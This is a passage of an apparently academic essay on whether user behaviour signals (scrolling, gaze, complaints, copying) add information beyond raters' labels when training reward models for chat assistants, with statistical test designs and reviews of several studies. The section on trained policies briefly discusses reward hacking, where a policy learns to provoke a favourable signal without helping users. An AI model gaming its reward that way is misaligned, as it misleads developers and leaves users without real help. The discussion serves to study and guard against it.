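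A user may give a different answer later because their circumstances have changed. At six in the evening, the user with the report might prefer the sympathetic reply, then find it cloying three days later, when the report is finished. Both answers could be sincere, but the first is the one that mattered at the time. Self-agreement after a few days may therefore understate how settled the original preference was. Repeating the question after ten minutes would avoid this, but the user would probably remember their first answer.

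### From ratings to choices between two replies

Most of these studies used rating scales, so applying their findings to pairwise labels requires an inference. Some of the disagreement they found would disappear in a pairwise comparison. Müller and colleagues found that raters differed greatly in strictness, and that counting those differences as error reduced the estimated reliability of a single rating to zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. But a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply, because each rater's strictness affects both replies equally.

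Other differences could make pairwise labels worse. The ratings in most of these studies cover a whole conversation, which gives an outsider several chances to work out what the user is like. A rater comparing two replies to one message may have far less information, and the replies may differ only slightly.

The closest test with pairwise choices is a small pilot in *AttuneBench*, by Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026). Participants talked to a chatbot about subjects such as money, friends and politics. At each turn, they compared three replies: the original, a second version the model wrote after learning what they wanted, and one they wrote themselves. Three outsiders then read seven of the conversations and predicted the users' choices. They were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

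The outsiders' predictions matched one another in 57.6% of comparisons on average, about as often as they matched the users' choices. One outsider had also been the user in one of the seven conversations and, when asked again weeks later, matched 60% of their own original choices. All three rates are close to 60%, which is what noise would produce, so they are no evidence that the users knew something the outsiders didn't.

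Seven conversations and one repeated user are too few to settle the matter, and the outsiders were predicting a choice rather than giving an opinion as ordinary raters do. Users may also have favoured the replies they wrote themselves. The outsiders did badly on a more direct test of implicit intent, in which they picked from a list what the user had wanted from the conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. Their answers overlapped with the users' by only 0.07 to 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best language model scored 0.71 on the full set of 200 conversations. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the outsiders may have ticked too few options. If they did miss the users' goals, the text probably contained much of what they missed.

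## How to test whether a user signal adds information

Suppose a developer notices that users who scroll straight to the tables after the reply about the report usually finish that evening, while users who pause for a minute usually don't. Scrolling might be a better predictor of who finishes than a reward model that sees only the text. It might also improve a prediction that already uses raters' labels, or improve it by more than further labels of the same cost would. Only the last of these would justify the expense of training on scrolling as well as on labels, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another.

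In a study of mouse movements and gaze by Chang and colleagues, models that used behaviour predicted users' preferences better than reward models given the query and the reply, which reached an accuracy of about 0.55 whatever their size. This result supports only the comparison with text, because the study did not compare behaviour with outside raters. Even one rater might also have beaten the text models, since 0.55 is barely above guessing. Chang and colleagues also picked the 50 most useful features by fitting a model to all their data. If that data included the pairs they later tested on, the selection favoured the behaviour models.

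A user signal can also predict less well than rater feedback on its own and still add information to it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem in measuring what the layers of a language model reveal about grammar. It describes a hypothetical layer that records a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't settle it. Because most words are unambiguous, this layer would do worse alone than a list of words with their usual parts of speech, but it would supply what the list lacks. The method therefore trains one predictor on the baseline and another on the baseline plus the new source, then takes the difference in their performance. In one model, an early layer had seemed to hold 0.04 bits more about parts of speech than a later one, but with this method the gap was only 0.02. Similarly, a user signal that appeared only when raters were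 wrong would do badly alone but well in combination with rater feedback.

### Added information, stated exactly

Let Y be the outcome, S the signal, T the prompt and reply, and L the raters' labels. The information that the signal adds is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; S | T, L) = H(Y | T, L) − H(Y | T, L, S)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, in bits, when we know everything to the right of the bar. Suppose that half of the users with a given text and label finish the report, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the signal splits them into two equal groups, of which 80% and 20% finish, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits and the signal has added 0.28. If half of each group finishes, it has added nothing.

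The definition assumes a predictor that can extract everything the text contains. Hewitt and colleagues note that, by this definition, an encrypted document holds as much information about its topic as the readable version. A conversation might also contain every clue to how the user will react, while the model reading it misses most of them. A signal could then improve the prediction even if everything in it was already in the text. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure usable information, which is what a chosen kind of model can extract, and a study of user signals has to do the same.

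In practice, this means fitting two regressions, one nested inside the other:

Y = a + b·t + c·L

Y = a + b·t + c·L + d·S

Here t is the outcome predicted from the prompt and reply by a model trained to do so. An ordinary reward model would be a poor substitute because it predicts what raters choose, so the signal would get credit for information about the outcome that was already available in the text. The researchers then compare the two regressions' errors on users held out from fitting. On the users included in fitting, the longer regression always fits at least as well, even if S is random numbers.

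### A criterion from medicine

Medical researchers have long looked for substitutes for outcomes that take years to observe. A trial that measures blood pressure can finish much sooner than one that waits for heart attacks. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a strict condition for calling such a measure a surrogate. Patients with the same surrogate measurements must face the same risk of the true outcome whichever treatment they received:

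P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. If both conditions hold and treatment effects on the surrogate don't cancel out, a test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the outcome.

For a chat assistant, the treatment is the reply a user receives, and the candidate surrogate is the reward model's score. If the warm and plain replies get the same score but 60% of users finish the report after one and 50% after the other, the score fails the criterion. The developer can then add scrolling as a second measure. If users with the same score and the same scrolling finish equally often whichever reply they received, scrolling has captured the part of the reply's effect that the score missed.

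A signal can predict the outcome well without showing which reply is better. For example, an experienced writer may scroll quickly and finish early whatever the assistant says. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022), a review of surrogate methods, separates two kinds of evidence. The first is whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. The second is whether, across many trials, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. The review quotes guidance from NICE, the British body that assesses medicines, that the first kind alone is not sufficient. Training a policy likewise requires evidence about replies, because the policy can choose its reply but not its user.

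Prentice argues that a surrogate's validity depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs, which can affect the heart by another route. Similarly, a scrolling pattern that is a useful signal when responses differ in warmth may be useless when they differ in jargon. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, and cited a large prevention trial in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all differed between the groups without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

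*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) applies Prentice's criterion to language models that stand in for human participants in experiments. This gives a practical test, though it can only detect failures. The test is to predict each person's outcome from the surrogate, subtract the prediction from the actual outcome, and average these errors separately for each treatment. Suppose a surrogate score predicts that 60% of users will finish after either reply, but 68% finish after the warm one and 52% after the plain one. The average errors are +8 and −8 points, so the score doesn't capture everything about the replies that affects whether users finish. Average errors near zero would be reassuring only for the replies tested.

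When a signal comes after the reply, comparing users who gave the same signal can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, users who thank the assistant for a curt reply may be unusually cheerful, which would make them a poor comparison for users who thank it for a warm one. Weir and Taylor describe a remedy by Frangakis and Rubin, who compare people who would have shown the same surrogate value (here, the same signal) under either treatment. This requires further assumptions because nobody can observe both values for the same person. It is safer to check whether, across many kinds of reply, the ones that change the signal most also change the outcome most.

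Even a good surrogate can fail the criterion because it is noisy. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.30, Persson and colleagues recovered an average of about 0.02 from one very noisy answer per person and 0.28 from the average of 200 answers. A single rater's label is also noisy, which can make a worthless user signal look valuable.

### How noise can pass for new information

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33. With these ratings as the control, ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths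 beyond the effect of heat in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

A rater's label is like the rough heat rating. Suppose the quality of a reply for a particular user has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. Suppose also that the label and the user's signal, both treated as graded scores to keep the arithmetic simple, each measure that quality with a reliability of 0.5. Half of the variation in each is then quality, and half is independent noise. The label's correlation with quality is √0.5, or 0.71, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.42. Squaring this gives 0.18, so the label explains 18% of the variation in the outcome.

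The same holds for the signal, and the label and signal have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, give the formula for the share that two such measures explain together:

R² = (0.18 + 0.18 − 2 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.24

Adding the signal raises the explained variation from 18% to 24%, even though the signal measures only the quality that the rater was already judging. With just over 100 users, a study would have an 80% chance of finding this gain statistically significant. Adding more users makes this false positive more likely. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with 3,000 cases, the false-positive rate was 48% instead of the intended 5%.

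A label from a second, independent rater would also raise the figure from 18% to 24%, because the numbers in the formula are the same. A second-rater control therefore compares one rater's label plus the signal with labels from two raters. If the researchers instead add the signal to both labels, it will again seem to contribute something, since a third noisy measurement also helps a little.

Now suppose the outcome also depends on something raters can't see, such as the user's wish for sympathy, and that the wish and the outcome have a correlation of 0.4. The wish is unrelated to the quality raters judge. A different signal measures only the wish, again with a reliability of 0.5. The table gives the share of variation explained in each case.

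| Independent labels | Labels alone | Labels and a signal of the same quality | Labels and a signal of the hidden wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 24% | 26% |
| 2 | 24% | 27% | 32% |
| 3 | 27% | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 33% | 33% | 41% |

The signal that repeats the raters' judgement adds 6 points when each pair has one rater label, but almost nothing when each pair has ten. The signal of the user's hidden wish adds 8 points however many labels there are. The change in gain as labels are added is therefore more informative than any single comparison, and a study with several labels per pair can measure it.

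A signal can also add new information and still be less useful than a second label. If the hidden wish had a correlation of only 0.3 with the outcome, one label and the signal together would explain 22.5% of the variance in the outcome, while two labels would explain 24%. The developer would do better to buy the second label at that price, even though no number of labels would reveal the wish.

With two labels per pair, researchers can also correct for noise by calculation. The correlation between the two raters, 0.5 in the example, estimates the reliability of one label. Dividing a label's observed correlations by the square root of its reliability gives the correlations a noiseless label would have. These are 0.42 / 0.71 = 0.6 with the outcome and 0.5 / 0.71 = 0.71 with the signal. If the signal predicts the outcome only through quality, its correlation with the outcome should be 0.6 ×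 0.71, or about 0.42. This matches the observed correlation, so the signal adds nothing in this example. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which do this for many variables at once and account for the uncertainty. "Quality" here means whatever raters agree on, including shared mistakes. That is the right baseline because more labels from the same raters would converge on it.

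Zoh and colleagues found that, when the exposure's reliability is held fixed, the false association grows as the measure of the confounder gets worse. They suggest that researchers might sometimes do best to put more resources into measuring the confounder than the exposure. In a test of user signals, the confounder is the rater's label, so a study that compares an eye tracker with one hurried label per pair is biased towards finding that the eye tracker adds information.

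### Setting up the conversations

A fair test needs replies that differ in one cue. For warmth, researchers could write three versions of the advice about the report. One opens with sympathy, another with a neutral sentence of the same length, and the third has no opening sentence. Comparing the neutral version with the short one shows the effect of length alone.

Each user should receive one version of the reply, chosen at random. Researchers can't observe how the warm reply would have affected a user who got the neutral one. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their average outcomes beyond chance is an effect of the reply. Ordinary chat logs don't allow this comparison, because a model might be warmer to users who seem upset, and those users might do worse for reasons unrelated to the warmth.

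Researchers should show the same few replies to many users so that they can hold the text constant and measure what the signal adds. They can't do this if every conversation is unique. Shah and Peters (2018) prove a general version of this in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. When the variable held constant is continuous, any test that limits false positives to 5% in every possible case has at most a 5% chance of detecting a real effect. The difficulty is similar for text that never recurs, although text isn't literally continuous. When the variable takes only a few values, as with a small set of replies, researchers can run an ordinary test within each.

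Researchers could have several thousand people correct a similar report with an assistant's help. At a fixed point, the assistant would tell users that the figures are out of date. Users would respond in their own words, and the assistant would then give one of the three prepared replies. The researchers would use rules written beforehand to sort users' messages into a few categories, such as frustrated or matter-of-fact. A bonus for finishing early would give participants something to lose, which role-players lack. The result would still apply mainly to people correcting reports, so the researchers would need to test other tasks and cues before drawing a general conclusion.

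The researchers measure each user's mood and skill before the reply appears, then include both in the two regressions. Without these controls, a signal could appear to add information only because it identifies users who were already fast writers. The researchers also ask a random half of the users to note privately what they want from the assistant, and compare the two halves to see whether being asked changes how people behave.

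### Collecting labels, behaviour and outcomes

At least two raters independently read each conversation up to the reply and compare the version the user received with one of the others. In the regressions, a label counts as +1 if the rater chose the version the user received and −1 if not. A second group of raters does the same task with better instructions, such as writing down what the user seems to want before choosing. A third group also reads the user's private note. These two groups' labels show whether better instructions, or knowledge of the user's intent, would make labels alone predict as well as ordinary labels and the user signal together.

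The day after the conversation, once the outcome is recorded, the researchers show each user both replies and ask which would have been better. Asking earlier could change the outcome. Since a preference may change overnight, a small random group could answer immediately, and the researchers would leave that group out of the main analysis. The users' answers help the researchers tell whether a rater misjudged the user's wishes or the signal predicts something the user doesn't care about.

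The researchers also log behaviour such as scrolling, pauses, follow-up messages and reactions, but they must not count a lack of reaction as disapproval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a reply but doesn't copy it. It also notes that some replies prompt more actions than others. A reply that ends with a question will probably get more follow-up messages, whatever users think of it. The researchers should therefore record "no reaction" as a separate category and, when they compare reaction rates, account for how likely each reply is to prompt a reaction.

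The outcome has to be delayed, fixed in advance and distinct from the signal. For example, it could be whether the corrected report passes a check the next morning at nine by someone who doesn't know which reply the user received. A satisfaction rating given straight after a thumbs-down might reflect the same moment of irritation, which would make the signal seem highly informative. Warmth may improve users' mood more than their reports, so the researchers could reasonably choose the next morning's mood as the main outcome, as long as they choose it beforehand. If they test ten independent outcomes at the 5% level and there are no real effects, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.

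### Shuffling the signals

To check whether an apparent gain is real, the researchers can group users who received the same reply after the same kind of message and whose labels match, then shuffle the signals among the users in each group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as a local permutation test. If the true signals improve the prediction more than the shuffled ones do in all but 9 of 999 shuffles, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.01.

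Shuffling the signal across all users would be misleading. People take longer to read longer replies, so reading time indicates which reply someone received. Shuffling across all users would break that link, so reading time might seem to add information when it had only identified the reply.

*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to shuffle the signals when texts vary too much for such groups. It makes swaps more likely when they fit the known relation between signal and text. That relation has to be estimated well, because errors can produce false positives. Neither kind of shuffle replaces the second-rater control, because users in the same group may still differ in ways that a second reader of their conversations would notice.

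### From better prediction to a better policy

A signal that improves the prediction may still fail to improve the policy. In training, the reward model has to score new replies that no user has seen, so it has no scrolling data for them and must rely on how users tended to scroll in past cases. If nothing in the conversation reveals a user's wish, the model can learn only an average across users, so a signal of that wish might be more useful for deciding what to say next to the same user.

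So the researchers need to train policies and compare them. They would first train separate reward models on ordinary labels, signals, both, and labels from the better-instructed raters, all at the same total cost. If a label costs $1 and a signal costs 25 cents, including equipment and processing, then $10,000 buys 10,000 labels, 40,000 signals, or 5,000 labels and 20,000 signals. Another reward model, trained on labels and shuffled signals, would show whether simply adding training data changes the policy. The researchers would then use each reward model to train a copy of the same starting policy, with the same penalty for drifting from it.

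New users then talk to one of these policies, chosen at random, and the researchers measure the same delayed outcome. The reward models' scores can't replace this step, because the relation between scores and the outcome they stand in for can change from one policy to another. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found such a change in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where they used cheap automated scores to predict more expensive judgements by GPT-5. They learned the relation between the two on one policy, then checked it on others with a small sample of GPT-5 judgements for each. The relation held for several ordinary policies, but the predicted judgements were much too high for one designed to be unhelpful. Their check requires only that errors average zero for each policy, which is weaker than Prentice's criterion, so errors for frustrated and calm users could cancel out unnoticed. Because the judgements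 came from GPT-5, the experiment tests the method and not whether scores predict effects on people.

Landesberg and Narayan also warn of the surrogate paradox, in which a policy raises a score that correlates with the outcome but makes the outcome worse. Reward hacking can cause this, since a policy may learn to provoke the scrolling without helping anyone finish. Landesberg and Narayan found that taking reply length into account made their rankings of policies more accurate, so the comparison of trained policies should report results at similar reply lengths as well as overall. The overall result still matters because a policy might help people by being brief.

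### How many users it would take

Westfall and Yarkoni estimated the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a new measure's real contribution after properly correcting for noise. They assumed that the new measure overlaps strongly with the old one and contains no error.

| Correlation of the signal with the outcome, after accounting for raters' judgement | Raters' judgement measured perfectly | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
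|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | probably tens of thousands |

If one label has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8. To detect a correlation of 0.2, a study could then use about 400 users and 1,600 labels instead of 2,300 users with one poor label each. Adding raters is probably cheaper than adding users, whom the researchers have to follow until the next day. These figures are minimums because real user signals are noisy too.

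Comparing the policies takes more people. If 60% of users finish the report with the policy trained on labels and 65% with the one trained on labels and signals, the rule of thumb used earlier for faint cues gives about 1,470 users per policy. A 2-point difference would require about 9,300. A smaller study could still rule out a large benefit, but finding no significant difference with 200 users per policy would be almost no evidence against a small one.

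### What each result would mean

Before collecting data, the researchers should write down how they will interpret the possible results. Several of the results below could occur together.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The signal beats the text-based reward model but adds nothing to the labels | Raters already supply what the signal contains. It may still be useful if it is cheaper. |
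| The signal adds to one label, but no more than a second label does, and its gain fades as labels accumulate | The signal repeats the raters' judgement. The developer should buy whichever is cheaper. |
| The signal keeps adding as labels accumulate, and shuffled signals add nothing | The signal contains something that raters' shared judgement lacks. |
| The signal predicts which users do well, but replies that change it don't change the outcome | The signal describes users and is a poor guide to choosing replies. |
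| Labels from better-instructed raters close the gap | The clue was in the text, and the original instructions failed to bring it out. User signals aren't needed for this cue. |
| Only raters who read the user's private note close the gap | The user's intent was hidden. The assistant may need to ask, because the policy can't see the note either. |
| The signal improves the prediction, but the policy trained with it is no better | The policy can't infer the useful part from the text, or training lost it. |
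| The policy trained with the signal improves the signal but not the outcome | The policy has learned to produce the behaviour without the benefit. |
| The policy trained on labels and signals gives better outcomes than the policies trained on either kind of label at the same cost | The signal is worth paying for, at least for this cue, task and group of users. |
| The policies' outcomes don't differ clearly | If the confidence interval excludes any worthwhile gain, the signal isn't worth its cost here. If it doesn't, the study was too small. |

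## Studies of user behaviour within a conversation

Following users until the next morning is expensive, so most researchers study what users do during the conversation, such as where they point the mouse, what they type next and whether they copy the reply. Because hardly any also ask outside raters to label the same conversations, their studies can show that a signal is useful, but seldom that it adds anything to the raters' labels.

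### Predicting choices from mouse and gaze

In the study by Chang and colleagues, crowd workers picked topics from lists of Wikipedia titles and questioned language models about them. In the pairwise version, answers from two models appeared side by side, and the worker had to pick the better one before asking the next question. At the start of a session, each worker calibrated a webcam program that estimated where on the screen they were looking. The website recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. The researchers removed 24 workers whose summaries of their conversations were weak or non-committal. The dataset contains 695 pairwise comparisons from the remaining 59.

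Chang and colleagues turned these records into features, such as how far into each reply the worker read, how long the worker spent on it, and the worker's average position in the text during each of 20 equal slices of time. They calculated nearly the same features for the mouse as for the gaze. They then predicted which reply the worker chose with a random forest, which here combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts the comparisons using up to five yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether the worker got further through the left reply than the right one.

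The researchers trained the forest on four fifths of the comparisons and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that each comparison was tested once. Small language models trained on the text alone predicted about 55% of the workers' choices, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no training on the task, predicted 53%. The forest reached 64% with its 50 most useful features, but given how the researchers picked those features, the 61% it reached with all features is a safer figure. At 61%, the forest correctly predicted about 36 more of the 695 choices than the text model did.

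Even 61% may be too high, because some features cover the whole period, including when the worker was marking the preferred reply. If the mouse tended to cross that reply on its way to the answer buttons, the forest was partly detecting the answer as the worker gave it.

Workers who got further through a reply were more likely to prefer it. With long replies, mouse movement closely matched gaze because workers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. With short replies, the two were only weakly related, and the forest's predictions depended more on gaze. A ten-word sympathetic opening needs no scrolling, so mouse movements would probably reveal little about how a user reacted to it.

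### Training a policy on the predictions

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices as labels for DPO. They trained each of eight small language models on all the replies in the dataset, then applied a variant called rDPO, which they say emphasises pairs where the predictor is confident. They added a term that keeps the chosen replies probable, because DPO often made both replies in a pair less likely. To compare each model before and after DPO, they had GPT-4.1-mini score its replies to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

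| Labels used for DPO | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average rise in quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | not applicable | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Predictions from gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Predictions from mouse movements | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Predictions from mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Each rise has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.35 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the most accurate predictor did not produce the best policies. Adding gaze data to the mouse data raised accuracy by 1.5 points but cut the rise in quality almost in half. Chang and colleagues suspect that the combined model fitted noise in the gaze data.

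The poor result for the workers' own choices is odder still, because the mouse data was used only to predict those choices, and more than a third of the predictions were wrong. The training method may explain this. The workers hadn't said how sure they were, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for their choices and couldn't give the clear ones more weight. Asking each worker how strongly they preferred the reply would allow a fairer comparison. Without that comparison, the 0.35 is not evidence that mouse movements contain information missing from the workers' choices.

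The human evaluation was small and covered only one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Two workers rated each of its replies to 30 questions. After DPO on predictions from mouse and gaze together, its replies scored 0.38 points higher than before. After DPO on predictions from text, they scored lower, by 0.05 points in one of the paper's tables and 0.41 in another. The workers didn't see replies from the version trained on mouse movements alone, which had produced the 0.35.

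Every analysis tried to predict the preference that the same worker stated moments later. Behaviour predicts that preference better than the text does, so a developer might use it to fill in labels that users never gave. The study can't show that behaviour adds anything to a label, because the worker's own label is what it predicts. Outside raters could still label the same 695 pairs, and it would be informative if mouse movements then improved on two raters' labels. Even that result wouldn't isolate tone or intent, because the replies came from different models and also differed in content and length.

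### Rewriting a reply after a complaint

Users can explain in their next message what was wrong with a reply, which they can't do with a mouse. Two groups of researchers tested whether such explanations help in training. Both had a language model write two replacements for each reply that drew a complaint, one after seeing the complaint and one from the original request alone, and then trained models on the replacements. They reached different conclusions.

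Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the replacements and trained Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B to imitate 20,000 of each kind. The table shows the results for complaints from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models. WildBench questions are longer and more detailed than the short ones in MT-Bench.

| Model and benchmark | Rewrites from the request alone | Rewrites using the complaint |
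|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are clear, and that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. For example, if one user asks for an essay and later complains that it is too long, the model learns to write shorter essays for everyone who sends a similar request.

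Some of the noise came from GPT-4o-mini, which was used to detect complaints. Measured against Liu and colleagues' hand labels of whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. So the worse results on WildBench don't show that correctly identified complaints are useless.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) got better results with more filtering in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study led from Meta. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise its own replies in response to users' complaints, and used DPO to make each revision more probable than the original. They also gave the policy a short summary of each user's preferences, which a language model had inferred from the user's earlier messages. On conversations held back from training, a judge preferred the resulting policy's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0%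 of the time, compared with 46.3% when the revisions ignored the complaints.

The policy gained 23.4 points over the starting model with quality filtering, but only 2.5 without it. One filter used Athene-RM-8B, an ordinary reward model of the kind developers train on preference pairs, to discard any revision that scored below the original reply. Most of the benefit therefore depended on combining complaints with conventional preference data.

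### Against reward models trained on preference pairs

Liu and colleagues did not train a model on raters' comparisons, so their study does not measure the difference between complaints and ordinary labels. Their other baseline was KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad, here according to whether the user praised or criticised them. KTO left Vicuna's MT-Bench score at 6.09 or raised it to 6.15, depending on the data.

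Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, do compare the two sources. They trained reward models on 186,000 replies from WildChat without any preference pairs. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers discarded the ambiguous middle level and numbered the others from 1 to 4. Their reward model estimates the chance that a reply belongs above each of the first three levels, and adds these chances up:

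score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If the chances are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this one is meant to be comparable across prompts.

The table compares the larger of their two models (8 billion parameters) with eight conventional reward models. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | WildReward 8B | Eight conventional reward models |
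|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8 to 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 69.7 | 42.1 to 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 59.2 to 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 60.6 to 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7 to 70.2 |

WildReward falls within the usual range on three benchmarks and exceeds it on two. Its clearest advantage is on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the factually better reply regardless of style and length. This skill is valuable, but it doesn't show that the model is sensitive to tone.

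Peng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B separately with WildReward and with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. At every step, Llama wrote eight replies to a prompt, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM. The 2.2-point difference is hard to attribute to user feedback because WildReward was built on Qwen3 and ArmoRM on Llama 3, and because ArmoRM had the lowest scores of the eight conventional models on two of the benchmarks discussed earlier.

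In another test, WildReward was much better than conventional reward models at predicting whether users had reacted well or badly to 948 held-out replies. The test favoured WildReward because the same procedure labelled both its training data and these reactions, and because it compared scores across different prompts, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't prepare a reward model for. Neither experiment combined user feedback with raters' labels, so neither tests whether user feedback improves a prediction that already includes those labels.

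Jin and colleagues come closer to that test with a second method. They generated 64 replies to each prompt, had Athene score them, and trained the policy to prefer the best to the worst. In one version, Athene also received the summary of the user's preferences, which might mention that the user likes statistics, and in the other it did not. Both versions used the same prompts and reward model, so the comparison shows the effect of knowing the user's preferences.

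With the summaries, the policy's replies beat ChatGPT's 51.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% without them. The policy trained on complaints was 4.1 points ahead of the version without summaries. Information about users made almost no difference on two standard benchmarks that involve no particular user (77.9 against 77.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 64.3 against 64.4 on Arena-Hard).

The advantage of the summaries also disappeared on the first message of a conversation, where the policy won 50.3% of comparisons with them and 50.6% without. The win rate rose to 54.7% when the policy itself could read the user's summary before replying. We would expect this if the summaries describe individuals rather than what makes a reply good in general.

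However, OpenAI's o3 model judged these results, not users. It read a summary of each user's preferences and decided which reply that user would like better. Training had rewarded agreement with the same kind of summary, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. In a separate study, ten people preferred the policy's replies to those of the original Llama 74.0% of the time, but they didn't compare them with those of the version trained without summaries. Jin and colleagues also had no second-rater control, so another round of ordinary labels might have helped as much as the summaries did.

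### Silence and copying

In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, Peng and colleagues found that 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A developer might therefore turn to actions such as copying a response, which users do without meaning to give feedback.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* treats a copy as evidence of two things at once. The user liked the reply, and the situation was one in which the user would act on it. If either is missing, there is no copy. Let p be the chance that the user likes the reply and t the chance that a user in this situation would act. When there is no copy, the chance that the user liked the reply anyway is

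P(liked | no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose that 60% of users like a reply, and that only those users ever copy it. After a factual question, 80% of satisfied users might copy the answer into a document, so the chance that a user who didn't copy it liked it is 23%. In casual conversation, perhaps only 10% of satisfied users copy anything, so the chance drops only to 57%. A developer who treated not copying as disapproval in both cases would train the reward model to penalise casual conversation.

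The proposed method trains one model to estimate p from the text and another to estimate t. It uses the formula to split each silent case into probabilities of "liked" and "disliked", updates both models, and repeats. The paper proves that the training objective is unbiased if these probabilities are correct, but that condition is hard to meet because the copy rate depends only on the product of p and t. A 6% copy rate could mean that 60% of users like the reply and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 60% of those copy it.

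In the paper's experiments, treating silence as disapproval explained 12% of the variation in the true labels of one dataset and 15% in another. The correction raised this to 31% and 52%, slightly more than the best existing corrections achieved. But the copying was simulated. The researchers took datasets with known labels and hid some of the good ones, using a rule that depended on whether the reply was good and not on the kind of task. The simulation therefore omitted the difference between factual questions and casual conversation that motivates the method. Because the simulated signal came from the labels, it couldn't have added information to them.

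The method also treats every copy as a sign of approval, which the paper lists as a limitation. It would count a user as satisfied even if they copied "What a miserable thing to find out at this hour" and sent it to a friend as a joke.

### Complaints that may be unfair

Users sometimes complain about a correct reply, such as a proper refusal of a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and corrected only about 572 of them in a dataset of 186,000. With this correction, the smaller version of their reward model chose a proper refusal over a harmful answer in 90.4% of test pairs, compared with 28.5% without it. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found users congratulating models for answering requests that the models should have refused.

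*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined whether users' reactions to a coding assistant were fair. The team, which develops the Qwen models, collected 125,528 work sessions in which senior engineers at its company used the assistant. A language model labelled whether each message from an engineer showed satisfaction with the assistant's last step and, separately, whether that reaction was fair. For example, if an engineer rejected work that followed the instructions exactly, the reaction would be labelled negative but unreasonable. The model judged only about 0.8% of complaints unfair.

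That figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary chat. The users were experienced professionals judging work they understood, and it is easy to check whether code runs. The language model also had to judge fairness from a record that left out much of the technical output.

Complaints about implicit intent pose a more basic difficulty. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks for a 2,000-word essay and then objects, "i said 2000 + word". The user hadn't said that, so the complaint is arguably unfair, but it reveals what the user had wanted. A model that judges fairness from the written request will tend to reject complaints about wishes that the request left out. If developers discard those complaints, they lose the messages most likely to reveal something an outside rater couldn't have known.

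### Tone and misunderstood requests

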